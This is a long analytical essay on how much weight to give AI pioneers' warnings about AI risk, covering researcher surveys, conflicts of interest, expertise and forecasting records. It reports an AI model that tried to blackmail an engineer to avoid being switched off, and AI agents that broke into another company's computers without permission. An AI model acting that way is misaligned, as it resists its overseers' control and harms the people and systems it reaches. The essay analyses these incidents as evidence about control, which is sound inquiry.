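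| When | Answers analysed | Response rate | Even odds of high-level machine intelligence by | Median chance of extinction or similar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June to August 2022 | 738 | about 17% | 2060 | 5% |
| October 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 5% |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 10% | 2042 | 10% |

The 2022 survey ended almost four months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the 2023 survey began four months after the extinction statement. Comparing their results is therefore a rough test of whether researchers took their view of the danger from the pioneers.

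Researchers' median estimates of the risk were the same in the 2022 and 2023 surveys. They stayed at 5% on the question in the table, 5% on a question about "extremely bad" long-run outcomes, and 10% on a version that specified extinction through people's inability to control AI. In both years the median respondent also gave a 10% chance that machines would be vastly better than people at every profession within two years of matching them, and a 60% chance within thirty. The main change was in the forecast date for high-level machine intelligence, which moved 13 years closer after moving by one year in the previous six.

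Hinton and Bengio had shortened their timelines and become alarmed, whereas the median researcher shortened theirs but gave the same estimate of risk as before. One possible reason is that the risk question sets no deadline, so somebody who thinks AI has a 5% chance of ending in disaster can expect it sooner without changing the 5%. Bengio wouldn't reason like that, because he thinks an earlier date leaves less time to learn how to control the machines. Most respondents either disagreed with that argument or hadn't considered it.

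The unchanged median weakens the pioneers' case, because the evidence that alarmed them evidently didn't alarm the typical expert. But a 5% chance of something like extinction is a lot, and it supports their case because researchers were already reporting it before Hinton or Bengio spoke, so it can't have come from their warnings. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) found the same 5% for extremely bad outcomes in its 2016 survey.

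Nearly all of the growth in support for safety research also came before the warnings. In 2016, 47% of researchers wanted the field to give it higher priority. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) reported a figure of 68% for 2019, using a broad definition of safety. The figure was 70% in 2023 and 72% in December 2024.

(Some respondents had met a shared source, however. The 2016 questionnaire itself contained an excerpt from Stuart Russell's argument and asked whether it pointed to an important problem.)

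It is harder to say why the dates moved, because ChatGPT and the warnings both came between the two surveys and the answers don't separate their effects. Predictions for specific tasks, such as folding laundry, moved only one year closer on average across the 32 tasks that AI Impacts asked about both times, and 11 of them moved further away. The 13-year shift may therefore have been partly a change of mood, although the task predictions had little room to move because respondents already expected most of those tasks within about a decade.

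In 2023, AI Impacts also invited authors from six publication venues, up from two. This probably made little difference, since Grace and colleagues found that authors from the old and new venues had similar opinions.

### Why the median doubled

Between October 2023 and December 2024, the median estimate of the risk rose from 5% to 10%, while the mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%. The changes differ so much because people tend to answer in round numbers, so a small shift in opinion can move the median from one round number to the next. The doubling of the median therefore doesn't show that the field became twice as worried.

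Suppose nine colleagues put the risk at 0, 1, 1, 5, 5, 10, 10, 20 and 50%. The median is the fifth answer, 5%, and the mean is 11.3%. If one of the two who said 5% changes her answer to 10%, the median doubles to 10%, while the mean rises to 11.9%. Hardly anyone chooses 6, 7 or 8%, so the median tends to stay the same for years and then jump.

In 2023, between 38% and 51% of respondents put the risk at 10% or more, depending on the wording of the question. In December 2024, the figure was 51% with the three wordings combined. Concern therefore probably rose modestly, more than a year after the pioneers spoke. Their warnings may have taken time to influence researchers, or researchers may have been reacting to better systems. The lower response rate may have changed the mix of respondents. Concern could also have risen slightly between 2022 and 2023 without changing the medians.

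Respondents worried more about what people would do with AI than about AI escaping control. In the latest survey, 83% thought that the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern over the next thirty years, and around 70% said the same of dangerous groups getting powerful tools, such as engineered viruses. For powerful AI with badly chosen goals, the figure was 46%. The wider field therefore supports the misuse half of the catastrophe claim more than the takeover half. Portfolio also mentions a different survey, of more than 4,000 AI researchers, in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern in answer to an open-ended question. That is compatible with a median of 10%, because people can take a risk seriously without it being their main concern.

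### Who answered

Between 83% and 90% of the people AI Impacts contacted never replied. If worried researchers were more likely to answer, the surveys overstate the field's concern. A forum user called lilly raised this objection in the comments on *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (Grace, 2024) and pointed out that leading medical journals ask for response rates above 60%.

Paul Christiano, a well-known AI safety researcher, asked how large the bias would have to be. Suppose 40% of respondents put the risk at 10% or more, and that such people were $k$ times as likely to answer as everyone else. Then their share of the whole field is

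$$\frac{0.4}{0.4+0.6k}.$$

If $k$ is 3, the true share is about 18%, less than half of what the survey found. Christiano thought that even 2 would be surprising, because the invitation was about progress in AI and response rates differed between groups, such as academics and people in industry, by a factor of about 1.5 at most. If $k$ is 1.5, the share is 31%. Lilly was not persuaded, and cited a computer scientist who sympathised with the worry about AI but found that the results didn't match what colleagues said in conversation.

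Grace's replies, in the comments and in the FAQ, are fairly strong:

- The invitation didn't mention risk, and about 95% of the people who answered anything in 2023 reached the end, so few can have left in disgust when extinction came up.
- People who had done their first degree in Asia were less likely than average to respond, and those who did respond gave higher risks. Correcting for that would make the field look more worried.
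- Only about 10% of respondents said that the social impact of smarter-than-human machines was a particular interest of theirs. Among those who had given it little or very little thought, the median risk was also 5%.

People who could barely remember thinking about the subject gave the same answer as everyone else. This is good evidence that committed worriers didn't produce the result, but it also means that the answer didn't depend on having thought about the subject. Christiano regarded respondents' lack of thought as a much larger complication than non-response. As he read the survey, typical researchers had not thought very seriously about AI's effects but found a range of bad outcomes intuitively plausible.

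AI researchers' hunches about catastrophic risk are private, and few can be copies of Hinton's opinion, but that doesn't make them strong evidence. They presumably share other influences, including the same news, training and films. Suppose 1,000 engineers who have never seen a footbridge all guess from the same postcard that it has a fault, and each guess has a likelihood ratio of 1.01, which makes it very weak evidence. If the guesses were conditionally independent, together they would multiply the odds of a fault by about 21,000, which could be enough to justify closing the bridge. But the council shouldn't close it on that basis, because the guesses all rely on the same postcard.

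The researchers surveyed may also share a bias towards their own field. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that such surveys may over-represent people who are optimistic about AI's potential, since people who choose to work on something are often optimistic about it. That would make their forecast dates too early, and surveying more researchers wouldn't correct the bias.

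### What they thought the question meant

Small changes in wording have large effects on the answers. In 2023 respondents gave a 50% chance that machines would do every *task* better than people by 2047, and the same chance that machines would be able to do every *occupation* by 2116. Since an occupation is made up of tasks, the two dates ought to be close, but Grace and colleagues say they don't know what accounts for the gap. The gap was still 56 years in the December 2024 survey.

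In both 2022 and 2023, the median answer to the extinction questions was 5% for extinction or something similar from any advance in AI, and 10% for the same outcome through loss of control. The second outcome can't be more likely, because it is one way for the first to happen. AI Impacts put the different versions to different people at random, so the inconsistency is in the group's answers, not any one person's. Perhaps naming a cause made the danger easier to picture. Either way, a few extra words in a question can account for a difference between 5% and 10% in these surveys, which is another reason not to make much of the rise in 2024.

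A more radical objection is that people say 5% when they mean a tiny probability. In an experiment by Karger and colleagues, respondents saw examples of rare events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of death by lightning, before answering in the form "1 in X". Their estimates of extinction were almost a million times lower than those given as percentages. AI Impacts replies that someone who means one in a million and feels obliged to type a whole number would type 0 or 1. It adds that, as far as Grace knows, only one study has found the effect. If careful thought usually shrank these estimates, people who had thought a lot about the subject should give lower ones, but they give similar or slightly higher ones.

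That seems a good defence of the claim that many researchers take the risk seriously, but the exact percentage is much less certain. Grace concedes that individual predictions vary so widely that most must be fairly inaccurate. In *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, Hanania points out that a quarter of the respondents in December 2024 put the risk at 1% or less and a quarter at 25% or more, and he concludes that the field "can't agree on anything". Still, such a spread is hard to reconcile with everyone copying the same few famous people.

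### Familiarity and concern

For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Severin Field surveyed 111 experts about their familiarity with basic AI safety concepts and their views on the arguments. He found that many skilled researchers knew little about the subject. Only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the technical name for the argument about instrumental subgoals. The people least familiar with AI safety were also the least concerned about catastrophe. According to the summary in *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), Field identified one camp that sees AI as a tool people can control and another that sees it as an agent they can't.

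A correlation between knowing AI safety concepts and worrying about AI doesn't show that researchers would worry more if they knew more, because those who already worry may be more likely to read about the subject. Suppose that 20 of 100 researchers already worry about AI, and that 15 of them read up on AI safety, as do 8 of the other 80. Even if nobody changes their mind, 65% of the 23 who now know the concepts are worried, compared with about 6% of the 77 who don't.

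Learning could have produced the same figures. Perhaps nobody was worried at first, 23 researchers heard a lecture on AI safety, 15 of them left it alarmed, and 5 of the people who missed it became worried for some other reason. A survey taken only once can't distinguish between these histories. People who know a lot about astrology are probably keener on it than average, but few people take this as evidence that astrology is true.

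If people who know the arguments worry more because they checked them and found them sound, their concern deserves extra weight and the calm of everyone else deserves less. If they sought out the arguments because they were already worried, their concern mainly reflects who was attracted to the subject. An experiment could test these explanations by giving the arguments to a random half of a group of researchers and comparing the two halves some months later.

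The histories of individual researchers give some help in the meantime. Bengio and Grosse both knew the argument for years without being much alarmed, and LeCun knows it well and still isn't, so familiarity is clearly not enough to produce concern. The AI Impacts surveys also suggest a weaker connection than Field's does, since those who had thought a lot about smarter-than-human machines gave only somewhat higher risks than the rest. (Having thought about the subject is not quite the same as knowing its vocabulary, so the results don't strictly conflict.)

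Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) have since interviewed 25 leading researchers for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, and 20 of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks. Academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than researchers at the leading companies were. The company researchers may have seen stronger evidence at work, or they may have joined those companies because they already expected AI to change everything.

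## Interest, expertise and forecasting record

Hinton and Bengio put their names to a warning about their own life's work, whereas researchers who estimate the danger in an anonymous survey risk nothing by it. Many people take this as a reason to believe the two men, regardless of where the argument came from. How good a reason it is depends on what they stood to lose, how much they know about each claim, and how their earlier predictions turned out.

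### Warnings that cost something

In the footbridge example, Marta runs a café on the far bank and depends on customers who cross the bridge, while Dev sells new footbridges. Marta wants the bridge to stay open, so suppose she would warn the council with probability 0.30 if it were dangerous and 0.05 if it were sound. For Dev, the probabilities are 0.95 and 0.80. Marta's warning has a likelihood ratio of 0.30/0.05 = 6, which raises the chance of a fault from 5% to 24%. Dev's has a ratio of about 1.2, which raises it only to 6%. Dev is about three times as likely as Marta to warn of a real fault, but his warning is weaker evidence because he would probably give it even if the bridge were sound.

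The opposite is true of reassurance. The chance of a fault drops to about 1% if Dev inspects the bridge and tells the council to keep its money, but only to just under 4% if Marta says the bridge is fine.

In *The Value of Biased Information* (1985), the political scientist Randall Calvert showed that it can be rational to seek out advisers who lean your own way, even if their advice is no easier to get. If you already favour a plan, unexpected opposition from an adviser who has always favoured such plans may be the only advice strong enough to change your decision. Myers (1998), in *When biased advice is a good thing*, applied this to foreign policy, where a hawk who advises against an attack gives a leader a warning that a neutral adviser can't. Voters seem to reason similarly. Knight and Chiang (2008) found that a newspaper's endorsement influenced fewer of them when it matched the paper's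 usual politics.

Marta's ratio of 6 depends on her rarely raising false alarms, though, and her stake in the café is only a reason to expect that she rarely does. If she is about to sell the café and retire, she might warn about a sound bridge 15% of the time, which would lower the ratio to 2.

Hinton was 75 and leaving Google anyway. The New Republic wrote that he had quit to concentrate on warning the public, which suggests a greater sacrifice than his own account, in which he left because he was old. The warning also brought him a great deal of attention, and an inventor who calls his invention dangerous is also calling it powerful. The economist Joshua Gans described Hinton's change of mind as a "Dr Frankenstein moment", a comparison that still credits Hinton with technical skill.

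But the warning did have a downside for Hinton, since it invited reproach for his own work. He told the *New York Times* that he consoled himself with "the normal excuse", that somebody else would have done the work if he hadn't. Gans didn't accept this, because few others had bet thirty years on neural networks.

Bengio gave up more, because he was still in the middle of his career and changed the direction of his research. Since 2025, however, he has run LawZero, a nonprofit that raises money to make AI safe, so his later warnings are a little more like Dev's. Even his recent optimism serves LawZero's interests, because it is about LawZero's own method.

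The extra credit for speaking against interest also applies only to the pioneers' claims about control and catastrophe. A man who has spent fifty years on neural networks flatters himself when he says that they will soon match people and then overtake them, but not when he says that nobody knows how to control them. If pride influenced the pioneers' claims about timing and capability, it pushed them towards the alarming answer.

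LeCun's reassurance in 2023 suited his employer, Meta, so it should be discounted as much as Marta's. His remark that the systems behind ChatGPT were "intrinsically unsafe" didn't suit Meta, which was building such systems, but it did support his own plans to replace them.

### How audiences react to a convert

Hinton's audience also hears a story about a man changing his mind, and psychologists have tested what such stories do to people. Lyons, Hasell and colleagues, in *Conversion Messages and Attitude Change* (2019), used a speech by Mark Lynas, an environmental campaigner who had helped lead the movement against genetically modified crops and then came round to them. In the spring of 2017 they showed 727 American adults one of three edits:

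- In a plain edit of ninety seconds, he made four points in favour of the crops, for instance that they need less insecticide.
- In an edit of about the same length, he also listed what he used to believe and called it myths.
- In an edit of just over three minutes, he explained the change as well. He had noticed that he trusted the science on climate while rejecting it on crops, and had gone off to read the research.

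People who saw either conversion edit rated Lynas's arguments about 0.28 points stronger, on a seven-point scale, than people who saw the plain one. They didn't find Lynas himself much more credible, with differences of 0.02 and 0.13 points that were small enough to be chance. By making the arguments seem stronger, the conversion improved attitudes to the crops by an estimated 0.15 points on a scale with a standard deviation of 0.75, a small effect. Hearing his reasons for changing his mind made no measurable difference.

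The comparison is flawed because more than half of the people who saw the plain edit (54%) also said that Lynas had changed his mind, against just over 90% in the other groups. If many of them knew or guessed his history, the experiment may have missed some of the trust that a convert earns. Lyons and colleagues cite two experiments from the 1970s in which converts earned such trust. In one, audiences thought better of a reformed alcoholic who argued against drink than of a lifelong teetotaller. Results were also mixed in an experiment on COVID-19 vaccines, described in University of Kansas' *Study finds conversion messages effective in reaching vaccine-hesitant populations* (2022). The effect depended on the convert's credibility among very hesitant people, and on how much people argued back among the less hesitant.

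This evidence concerns whom people believe, and a convert can be persuasive and wrong. But Lynas's four points were the same in every edit, and they seemed stronger coming from someone who had once rejected them. The argument about instrumental subgoals could likewise seem stronger to a listener when it comes from Hinton, because he ignored it for years. If it does, she has already counted his change of mind in his favor and shouldn't count it again when she assesses him as a witness. The parallel isn't exact, since Lynas moved from fearing a technology to supporting it, and Lyons and colleagues warn that a change in the opposite direction might work differently.

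### Which converts make the news

Suppose there are 200 senior AI researchers, and that over five years ten become alarmed and ten become less worried, all for personal reasons unrelated to whether the danger is real. Journalists can then interview ten researchers who have become frightened of their own work. The other ten get less attention because becoming slightly less worried is less newsworthy. Someone who reads only the interviews will think that experts as a group are becoming more alarmed, although equal numbers have moved in each direction.

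Selection after the fact matters less for Hinton and Bengio than for most converts, because they belong to a very small group chosen before any of its members had raised the alarm. ACM named them and Yann LeCun as Turing Award laureates in 2019. If each of the three had a one in twenty chance of becoming alarmed for no good reason, independently of the others, the chance that at least two would is only 0.7%. The chance would be higher in practice, because the three share a background and so aren't independent. Treating the laureates as the relevant group is also partly a choice. If they had all stayed calm and two other famous researchers had become alarmed, people would now be citing those two.

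Some people have moved at least partly the other way. Bengio, for example, has recently expressed optimism. *A decade after the 'Godfather of AI' said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Dario Amodei had warned that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level office jobs within five years, but has more recently argued that it may change and expand some kinds of work. Amodei's change concerns jobs rather than any of the four claims. None of these examples is a leading researcher who held all four claims in 2023 and has since dropped them.

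Hinton and Bengio are still as alarmed as they were in 2023, which counts slightly in their favour, because mere shock at a fluent chatbot would probably have faded by now. It counts only slightly because it would be embarrassing to take back a warning they have repeated on television for three years.

### What they are experts in

Linus Pauling won two Nobel Prizes, one for chemistry and one for campaigning against nuclear weapons. He then told the public that huge doses of vitamin C could treat cancer, and when medical researchers found no benefit, he accused them of fraud. *Epistemic Trespassing*, by the philosopher Nathan Ballantyne (2018), uses him as an example of an expert who passes judgment in a field where he lacks competence. Ballantyne counts someone as an expert in a field if they have enough of its evidence to answer its questions reliably and enough skill to interpret that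 evidence.

The less obvious cases involve what Ballantyne calls *hybridized questions*, which need evidence or skills from several fields. What killed the dinosaurs is one, since it takes geologists and climatologists as well as people who study fossils. Experts who see that they lack part of what such a question requires have a reason to be less confident, he argues, unless they have one of these defences:

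- The other field has nothing relevant to offer.
- Their own evidence settles the matter.
- Their own skills carry over.

Whether AI will cause a catastrophe is a question that spans several fields. In his FAQ, Bengio estimates the risk by multiplying probabilities. The first is the probability that people will know how to build a cheap superhuman AI within ten years, and he is as well placed as anyone to judge it. He also knows a lot about how training can give a system aims that nobody intended. He has less expertise on whether somebody would deliberately give such a system a catastrophic goal, which depends on the behaviour of murderous people, or on whether existing defences would hold, which virologists and computer security experts, among others, are better placed to judge.

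Skills sometimes carry over to new problems. Ballantyne describes an experiment in which schoolboys in Cincinnati shot BB guns at a target under water, some of them after a lesson on how water bends light. When the experimenters moved the target to a different depth, the boys who had had the lesson needed fewer shots to hit it than the others. The lesson helped because the same principle applied at both depths. So Hinton's and Bengio's experience of training networks is useful for judging the control claim if superhuman systems will go wrong in roughly the way small ones do. It is hard to see how it would help predict the behaviour of governments. Ballantyne adds that people whose skills have failed to carry over often think they have succeeded.

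One reply is that nobody is an established expert on the last question, so the pioneers could not be trespassing on anyone's field. Hinton made much the same point in July 2025, when he told an interviewer that we have "no experience" of dealing with things smarter than us, according to the transcript published by Digital Watch. *Epistemic trespassing, or epistemic squatting?*, a post on the economics blog Noahpinion, questions more broadly who gets to decide which experts have authority over a question, and objects that Ballantyne never considers the good that trespassers can do.

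The reply that nobody is an expert on catastrophe defends Hinton's right to speak, but it is rather self-defeating as a reason to believe him. If nobody is an expert, neither is Hinton, and his 20% estimate deserves no more deference than a thoughtful outsider's. There are also experts on parts of the question, such as engineered viruses and attacks on power grids. Ballantyne notes that it is much harder to know that another field has nothing to offer than to say so.

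Levy and Varley suggest a more useful test in *Mind the guardrails*. They think trespassers are justified more often than most philosophers allow, but that a justified trespasser needs to know whose opinions to take very seriously, as well as having the right skills and evidence. Bengio does fairly well on this test, since he read the safety literature and looked for people who disagreed. Hinton's record is more mixed. He lowered his estimate of the risk out of respect for other people's views, and when the conversation turned to inequality he pointed out that he was "a scientist, not an economist", but he is less cautious about the nature of mind.

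Hinton told Lambert that there is no "inner theatre" in which people picture things, and that ChatGPT understands in the same way that people do. In Marginal Revolution's *What does Geoffrey Hinton believe about AGI existential risk?*, the economist Tyler Cowen disagreed. He also thought the point irrelevant, because a machine quite unlike a human mind could still be dangerous. Cowen's larger complaint was about a movement that relies on one-sentence statements and famous signatures. If people are to believe the claim because Hinton does, they should examine his reasons.

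Hinton and Bengio's warnings mostly deserve credit either for expertise or for speaking against their own interest, but not for both. They know most about timing and capability, where a warning also makes their work look important. Their warnings about control and catastrophe went most clearly against their interest, but they know less about those subjects. The case for giving both kinds of credit is strongest on control, because their experience of training networks has some bearing on it.

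### A thirty-year bet and a five-year forecast

Hinton worked on neural networks for decades while most of his colleagues thought they were a dead end, and he turned out to be right. Few forecasters have a success as impressive. But it is only one success, and it is subject to a selection effect. If twenty researchers each spend a career on a different unfashionable method and one method works, its champion will seem to have had exceptional foresight because the other nineteen get little attention. Hinton had detailed technical reasons for his confidence, so his success wasn't just luck, but it doesn't show that he is right about how neural networks will affect the world.

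Hinton's best-known forecast about AI's effect on jobs turned out badly. At a conference in Toronto in 2016, he said that people should stop training radiologists because it was "completely obvious" that deep learning would outperform them within five years. According to The New Republic's account, he added that it might take ten. He compared radiologists to the cartoon coyote who has run off the cliff but hasn't looked down. The economist Joshua Gans, who was in the room, found the argument compelling. Nobody on stage objected, including Bengio.

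The ten years are now up. The number of radiologists in the United States has grown by about 10%, and there is a shortage of them. Their average pay reached $571,000 in 2025, as Quiroz-Gutierrez reported. The reasons are partly technical. In 2025 most image-reading programs could look for only one thing in one type of image, so a radiologist would have had to switch between dozens of them to get through a day's work. The programs also need huge numbers of well-labelled images, which often don't exist. Other reasons are unrelated to how well a program reads scans. Gans, drawing on an article by Deena Mousa, writes that diagnosis takes up only about a third of a radiologist's time and that a retrained program needs fresh approval from the regulator. Medicare pays only if a licensed doctor does the final reading.

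Hinton has partly admitted that he was wrong to predict AI would replace radiologists. In May 2025 he told the *New York Times* that he had spoken too broadly, had meant only the analysis of images, and was wrong about the timing but not the direction (AuntMinnieEurope, *Hinton admits mistake in predicting AI will replace radiologists*). Two months later he said his timing had been off "by about a factor of three", partly because he had underestimated how conservative doctors are. When the interviewer worked out that this meant 2031, Hinton said he would be foolish to claim exactly three after getting it so wrong once (Digital Watch).

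Hinton's clarification is a bit generous to himself. Someone who expects machines to read the scans while doctors do everything else has no obvious reason to stop training doctors. Gans separates Hinton's prediction, which was within his expertise, from his advice, which wasn't. Being wrong only about timing is also a poor excuse when the claim at issue is about timing. If Hinton's guess of 5 to 20 years for AI smarter than people is off by the same factor of three, it becomes 15 to 60 years, or 2038 to 2083. That range still fits "a few decades" at the near end but hardly does at the far end.

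Hinton's radiology forecast is the only one of his dated forecasts that has clearly proved too fast, and in other cases the pioneers expected AI to progress more slowly than it did.

| Forecast | Claim | By late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Hinton, 1980s to 2000s: perhaps 100 years to AI like that of 2023 | Timing | Much too slow |
| Bengio, before ChatGPT: decades until a machine could pass for a person in conversation | Timing | Much too slow, by his own later judgement |
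| Hinton, 2016: AI better than radiologists in five years, or maybe ten | Timing, for one job | Too fast |
| LeCun, 2023: more controllable designs replace today's language models within five years | Control | Open until 2028, with no replacement so far |
| Hinton and Bengio, 2023: human-level AI within about 20 years | Timing | Open until 2043 |

Three settled forecasts are too few for statistics. Still, the pioneers underestimated how quickly general learning systems would improve in the laboratory, while Hinton overestimated how quickly AI would change hospitals, where regulators, insurers and patients affect its adoption. That is a reason to trust them more on capability than on consequences, including catastrophe. The distinction isn't perfect, because the scan-reading programs were also less capable than Hinton expected. If he underestimates how much the world slows a technology down,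 he may also be underestimating how much time people will have to react.

False alarms can also do harm. A radiologist in Texas told Quiroz-Gutierrez that talk of AI replacing radiologists might put students off and make the shortage of radiologists worse. But the doctor who recalled Hinton's forecast in The New Republic was at college when he made it, and went into medicine anyway.

### Capability since 2023

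In 2025, researchers at Apple gave increasingly hard logic puzzles to *reasoning models*, language models that work through a problem in steps before answering. Beyond a certain difficulty the models failed, and the researchers concluded that this way of building AI might have a limit. Hinton thought they had drawn "entirely the wrong lesson". He said in the Digital Watch transcript that a young person who gives up on a very hard puzzle can still reason but isn't very good at it yet.

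Hinton's reading has held up better. The models of 2025 gave up on hard puzzles, but a later model contributed to the proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026. This is good evidence for the timing claim, because many people expected this kind of thinking to be the hardest for machines. It is weaker evidence for the capability claim, because a person and a machine did the work together. It doesn't show that the machine alone has gone well beyond people, even in mathematics.

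Progress in the physical world has been slower, as LeCun pointed out at the time, so the timing claim is less well supported than the proof alone suggests. A long delay in robotics might undermine Hinton's dates, but not his arguments about how networks learn and share knowledge.

### Control since 2023

Some of the evidence on control concerns machines that did things nobody wanted. Hinton's favourite example in 2025 was a language model that tried to blackmail an engineer who was about to switch it off. He gave two different explanations. He said the model had learned to do it "by absorbing a lot of text from the internet", and also that it had goals it knew it couldn't achieve once it was off. If the model was reproducing what threatened characters do in stories, the episode is better evidence about its training text than about instrumental subgoals. If it worked out that being switched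 off would defeat its goals, it did what Russell and Omohundro had predicted. Roger Grosse's method of tracing an output back to the training text might help to distinguish these explanations. Until someone does so, the blackmail only moderately supports the control claim.

In a 2023 interview with the *New York Times*, which Gans quoted at the time, Hinton worried about people letting AI systems run code that the systems themselves write. OpenAI's agents were doing that when they broke into Hugging Face's computers in July 2026. Hinton had therefore identified a real danger three years before it arrived, without appealing to superintelligence.

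The break-in is direct evidence that one of the leading AI companies could not keep its agents within bounds in 2026. How strongly it supports the control claim depends on how surprising it would be if LeCun were right, and he had always expected some early failures. Suppose an incident of this kind by late 2026 had a 90% chance if people don't know how to control such systems, and a 45% chance if control is ordinary engineering that they are still learning. The likelihood ratio is then 2, which makes the break-in useful evidence, but weaker than one report from Ruth. Other incidents in the same "recent string" add less than the same number of independent incidents would if they involved the same kind of model and the same kind of flawed sandbox.

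These incidents hardly test the catastrophe claim, because none of them shows whether people could stop a far more capable system. They do make misuse easier to imagine, since a criminal could presumably tell agents to do on purpose what OpenAI's agents did without permission. Hinton said of his own 20% that such numbers are "all just gut feelings" and that there is no really good way to estimate them. Forecasters also have no track record on human extinction against which to check such estimates.

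## How much the testimony adds to the count

A reporter asked Hinton whom an ordinary person should believe when the three Turing laureates disagree. "I would go for the supermajority," he joked, in Toronto Life's *Rage Against the Machine*. But a two-to-one majority doesn't show how much evidence there is, because that depends on where each person got each claim.

| | Timing | Capability | Control | Catastrophe |
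|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hinton | Own evidence | Own evidence and own reasoning | Own reasoning in part; subgoal argument probably taken from others | Misuse: own reasoning. Takeover: partly taken from others |
| Bengio | Own evidence and own reasoning | Taken from others (Hinton) | Taken from others (Russell, Krueger), then checked | Misuse: own reasoning. Takeover: taken from others |
| Russell | Own reasoning, but weak support | Own reasoning in part | Taken from others, with own reasoning added | Takeover: follows from control. Misuse: source not known |
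| Hofstadter | Own evidence | Own evidence | Not known | Not known |
| Grosse | Own evidence | Not known | Taken from others | Taken from others |
| Duvenaud | Not known | Probably taken from others | Taken from others | Own reasoning in part |
| LeCun | Accepts a loose version; own reasoning | Mostly accepts; source not known | Rejected | Takeover: rejected. Misuse: plays it down |

The agreement is least independent on control, as the table shows. The table also shows it as most nearly independent on timing and capability, but this overstates its independence on timing.

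"Own evidence" in the timing column means that people judged the evidence for themselves, not that each had different evidence. Hinton, Bengio and Hofstadter were all reacting to much the same chatbots. Bengio also had his own research on reasoning, and Grosse and Duvenaud were worried before ChatGPT came out, so the agreement is still some evidence. But it is less independent than four identical cells suggest.

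Fewer witnesses speak to capability, and they reached their views by more varied routes. Hinton had evidence that almost nobody else had. Toronto Life reports that the low-power system he was working on got worse as it became more brainlike. He had spent fifty years assuming that it would get better. This is about as close as anyone in the table comes to checking the question independently, though the evidence is ambiguous, because evolution may have found a good way for brains to learn that Hinton didn't find. Hofstadter gave up a theory of the mind that language models seemed to contradict, and Russell reasoned that a machine able to read would soon know more than any person. It would be surprising if the same mistake explained all three views.

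Bengio, Russell, Grosse and Duvenaud all drew on the same body of writing about control, and Hinton probably drew on part of it. LeCun knew the argument and rejected it.

Some cells could change with more information about Hinton's talks with Grosse or the source of his doubts in 2015. If he had read *Superintelligence* the year before, his cell on control would contain little more than "taken from others". Even his old timeline is uncertain. In March 2023 he recalled it as 20 to 50 years, but by May he gave it as "30 to 50 years or even longer" in a *New York Times* interview excerpted in *A brief collection of Hinton's recent comments on AGI risk*.

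### Who influenced whom

Bengio took the argument about misaligned aims from Russell and could check only part of it from his own experience. If Russell and the writers before him were wrong to imagine machines that pursue a goal single-mindedly, Bengio, Grosse and Duvenaud have probably inherited the mistake.

Bengio took the explanation of why digital minds would surpass human ones from Hinton. He is well able to spot an engineering mistake in it, such as one about how fast copies of a network can share what they learn. He is less likely to spot a mistake about the brain, and he can't rerun Hinton's failed search for a brainlike method. The science writer Philip Ball thought Hinton had made a mistake about the brain. In comments Tyler Cowen quoted on Marginal Revolution, Ball said Hinton seemed to think only scale separated deep learning from the human mind, which is not how cognitive scientists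 see it.

Grosse seems only to have encouraged Hinton to speak, which doesn't weaken Hinton's verdict. In Digital Watch's *Keynote interview with Geoffrey Hinton (remote) and Nicholas Thompson (in-person)* (2024), Hinton said that he was already frightened when he began talking to Grosse and other worried people, around March 2023, and that they encouraged him to go public. But Grosse had long accepted the usual arguments about control, so he was unlikely to find a flaw in them. LeCun, who had been Hinton's friend for decades according to the New Statesman, was much more likely to find one.

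In The Spectator's *Geoffrey Hinton, the ‘godfather of AI,’ on the dangers that lie ahead*, Hinton also said that he talked regularly to his former student Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI, who was "quite concerned". Whether either of them changed the other's mind is unknown. Sutskever signed the extinction statement too, so at least two of its signatories had been discussing their concerns with each other.

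Nearly everyone in the table also had ChatGPT and GPT-4 in common. Hinton gave the chatbot jokes to explain and brain teasers to solve, and it did both. Bengio looked for cases where it became incoherent. Their tests differed, but they were testing the same kind of system, so some mistakes would go unnoticed in both. If a riddle and its answer were in the training text, the chatbot could appear to reason when it was mostly remembering, and every tester who tried a well-known riddle would be fooled in the same way. Adding testers wouldn't have fixed this, because they needed new riddles or a look at the training data.

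The links between the pioneers have multiplied since 2023. Garrison Lovely, a journalist who covers AI, points out that Hinton and Bengio are listed first on an October 2023 paper, "Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress". "Managing AI Risks" says that nobody knows how to align AI reliably with complex values, and this joint statement should count as one piece of testimony rather than two.

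### Six people and 350 signatures

The formula for the effective number of sources requires a correlation, and nobody has measured one for these people, so one can only try several values. The results below are for Hinton and Bengio alone, for the six people in the table who raised an alarm, and for the 350 or so who signed the extinction statement.

| Correlation of errors | Hinton and Bengio | All six | 350 signatories |
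|---|---|---|---|
| Low (0.2) | 1.7 | 3.0 | 4.9 |
| Middle (0.5) | 1.3 | 1.7 | 2.0 |
| High (0.8) | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.2 |

The low row seems roughly right for capability, the middle row for timing and the high row for control. These are guesses, based on how many different ways people arrived at each claim. In the middle row, going from six people who have explained their reasoning to 350 signatories adds the equivalent of about 0.3 of an independent witness.

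Even that may overstate the evidence from the signatures, because the formula counts all the signatories as equally good judges and leaves out everyone who declined to sign.

A single correlation hides differences between people, too. When correlations differ, the effective number for a simple average is $n^2$ divided by the sum of all the correlations, counting each pair in both directions and each person's correlation with themselves as 1. Take the five who have spoken about control. Suppose that the errors of Russell, Bengio, Grosse and Duvenaud have a correlation of 0.8 with one another, and that Hinton's have a correlation of 0.4 with each of theirs. Then all five together count as

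$$\frac{25}{5 + 12(0.8) + 8(0.4)} = \frac{25}{17.8} \approx 1.4.$$

Hinton and Russell alone count as 2/1.4, which is also about 1.4. On these assumptions, averaging all five views is no better than averaging only those two.

### With LeCun and without him

The control claim is the best one for a full calculation because its sources are the most interdependent and LeCun rejects it outright. The inputs are illustrative because there are no established values to look up, and readers who disagree with one can change it.

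- Before hearing from anyone, the listener puts the control claim at 20%, or odds of 1 to 4.
- Russell's warning has a likelihood ratio of 2.
- Hinton's has a ratio of 1.5 once the listener has Russell's, because he had probably heard some of the same argument.
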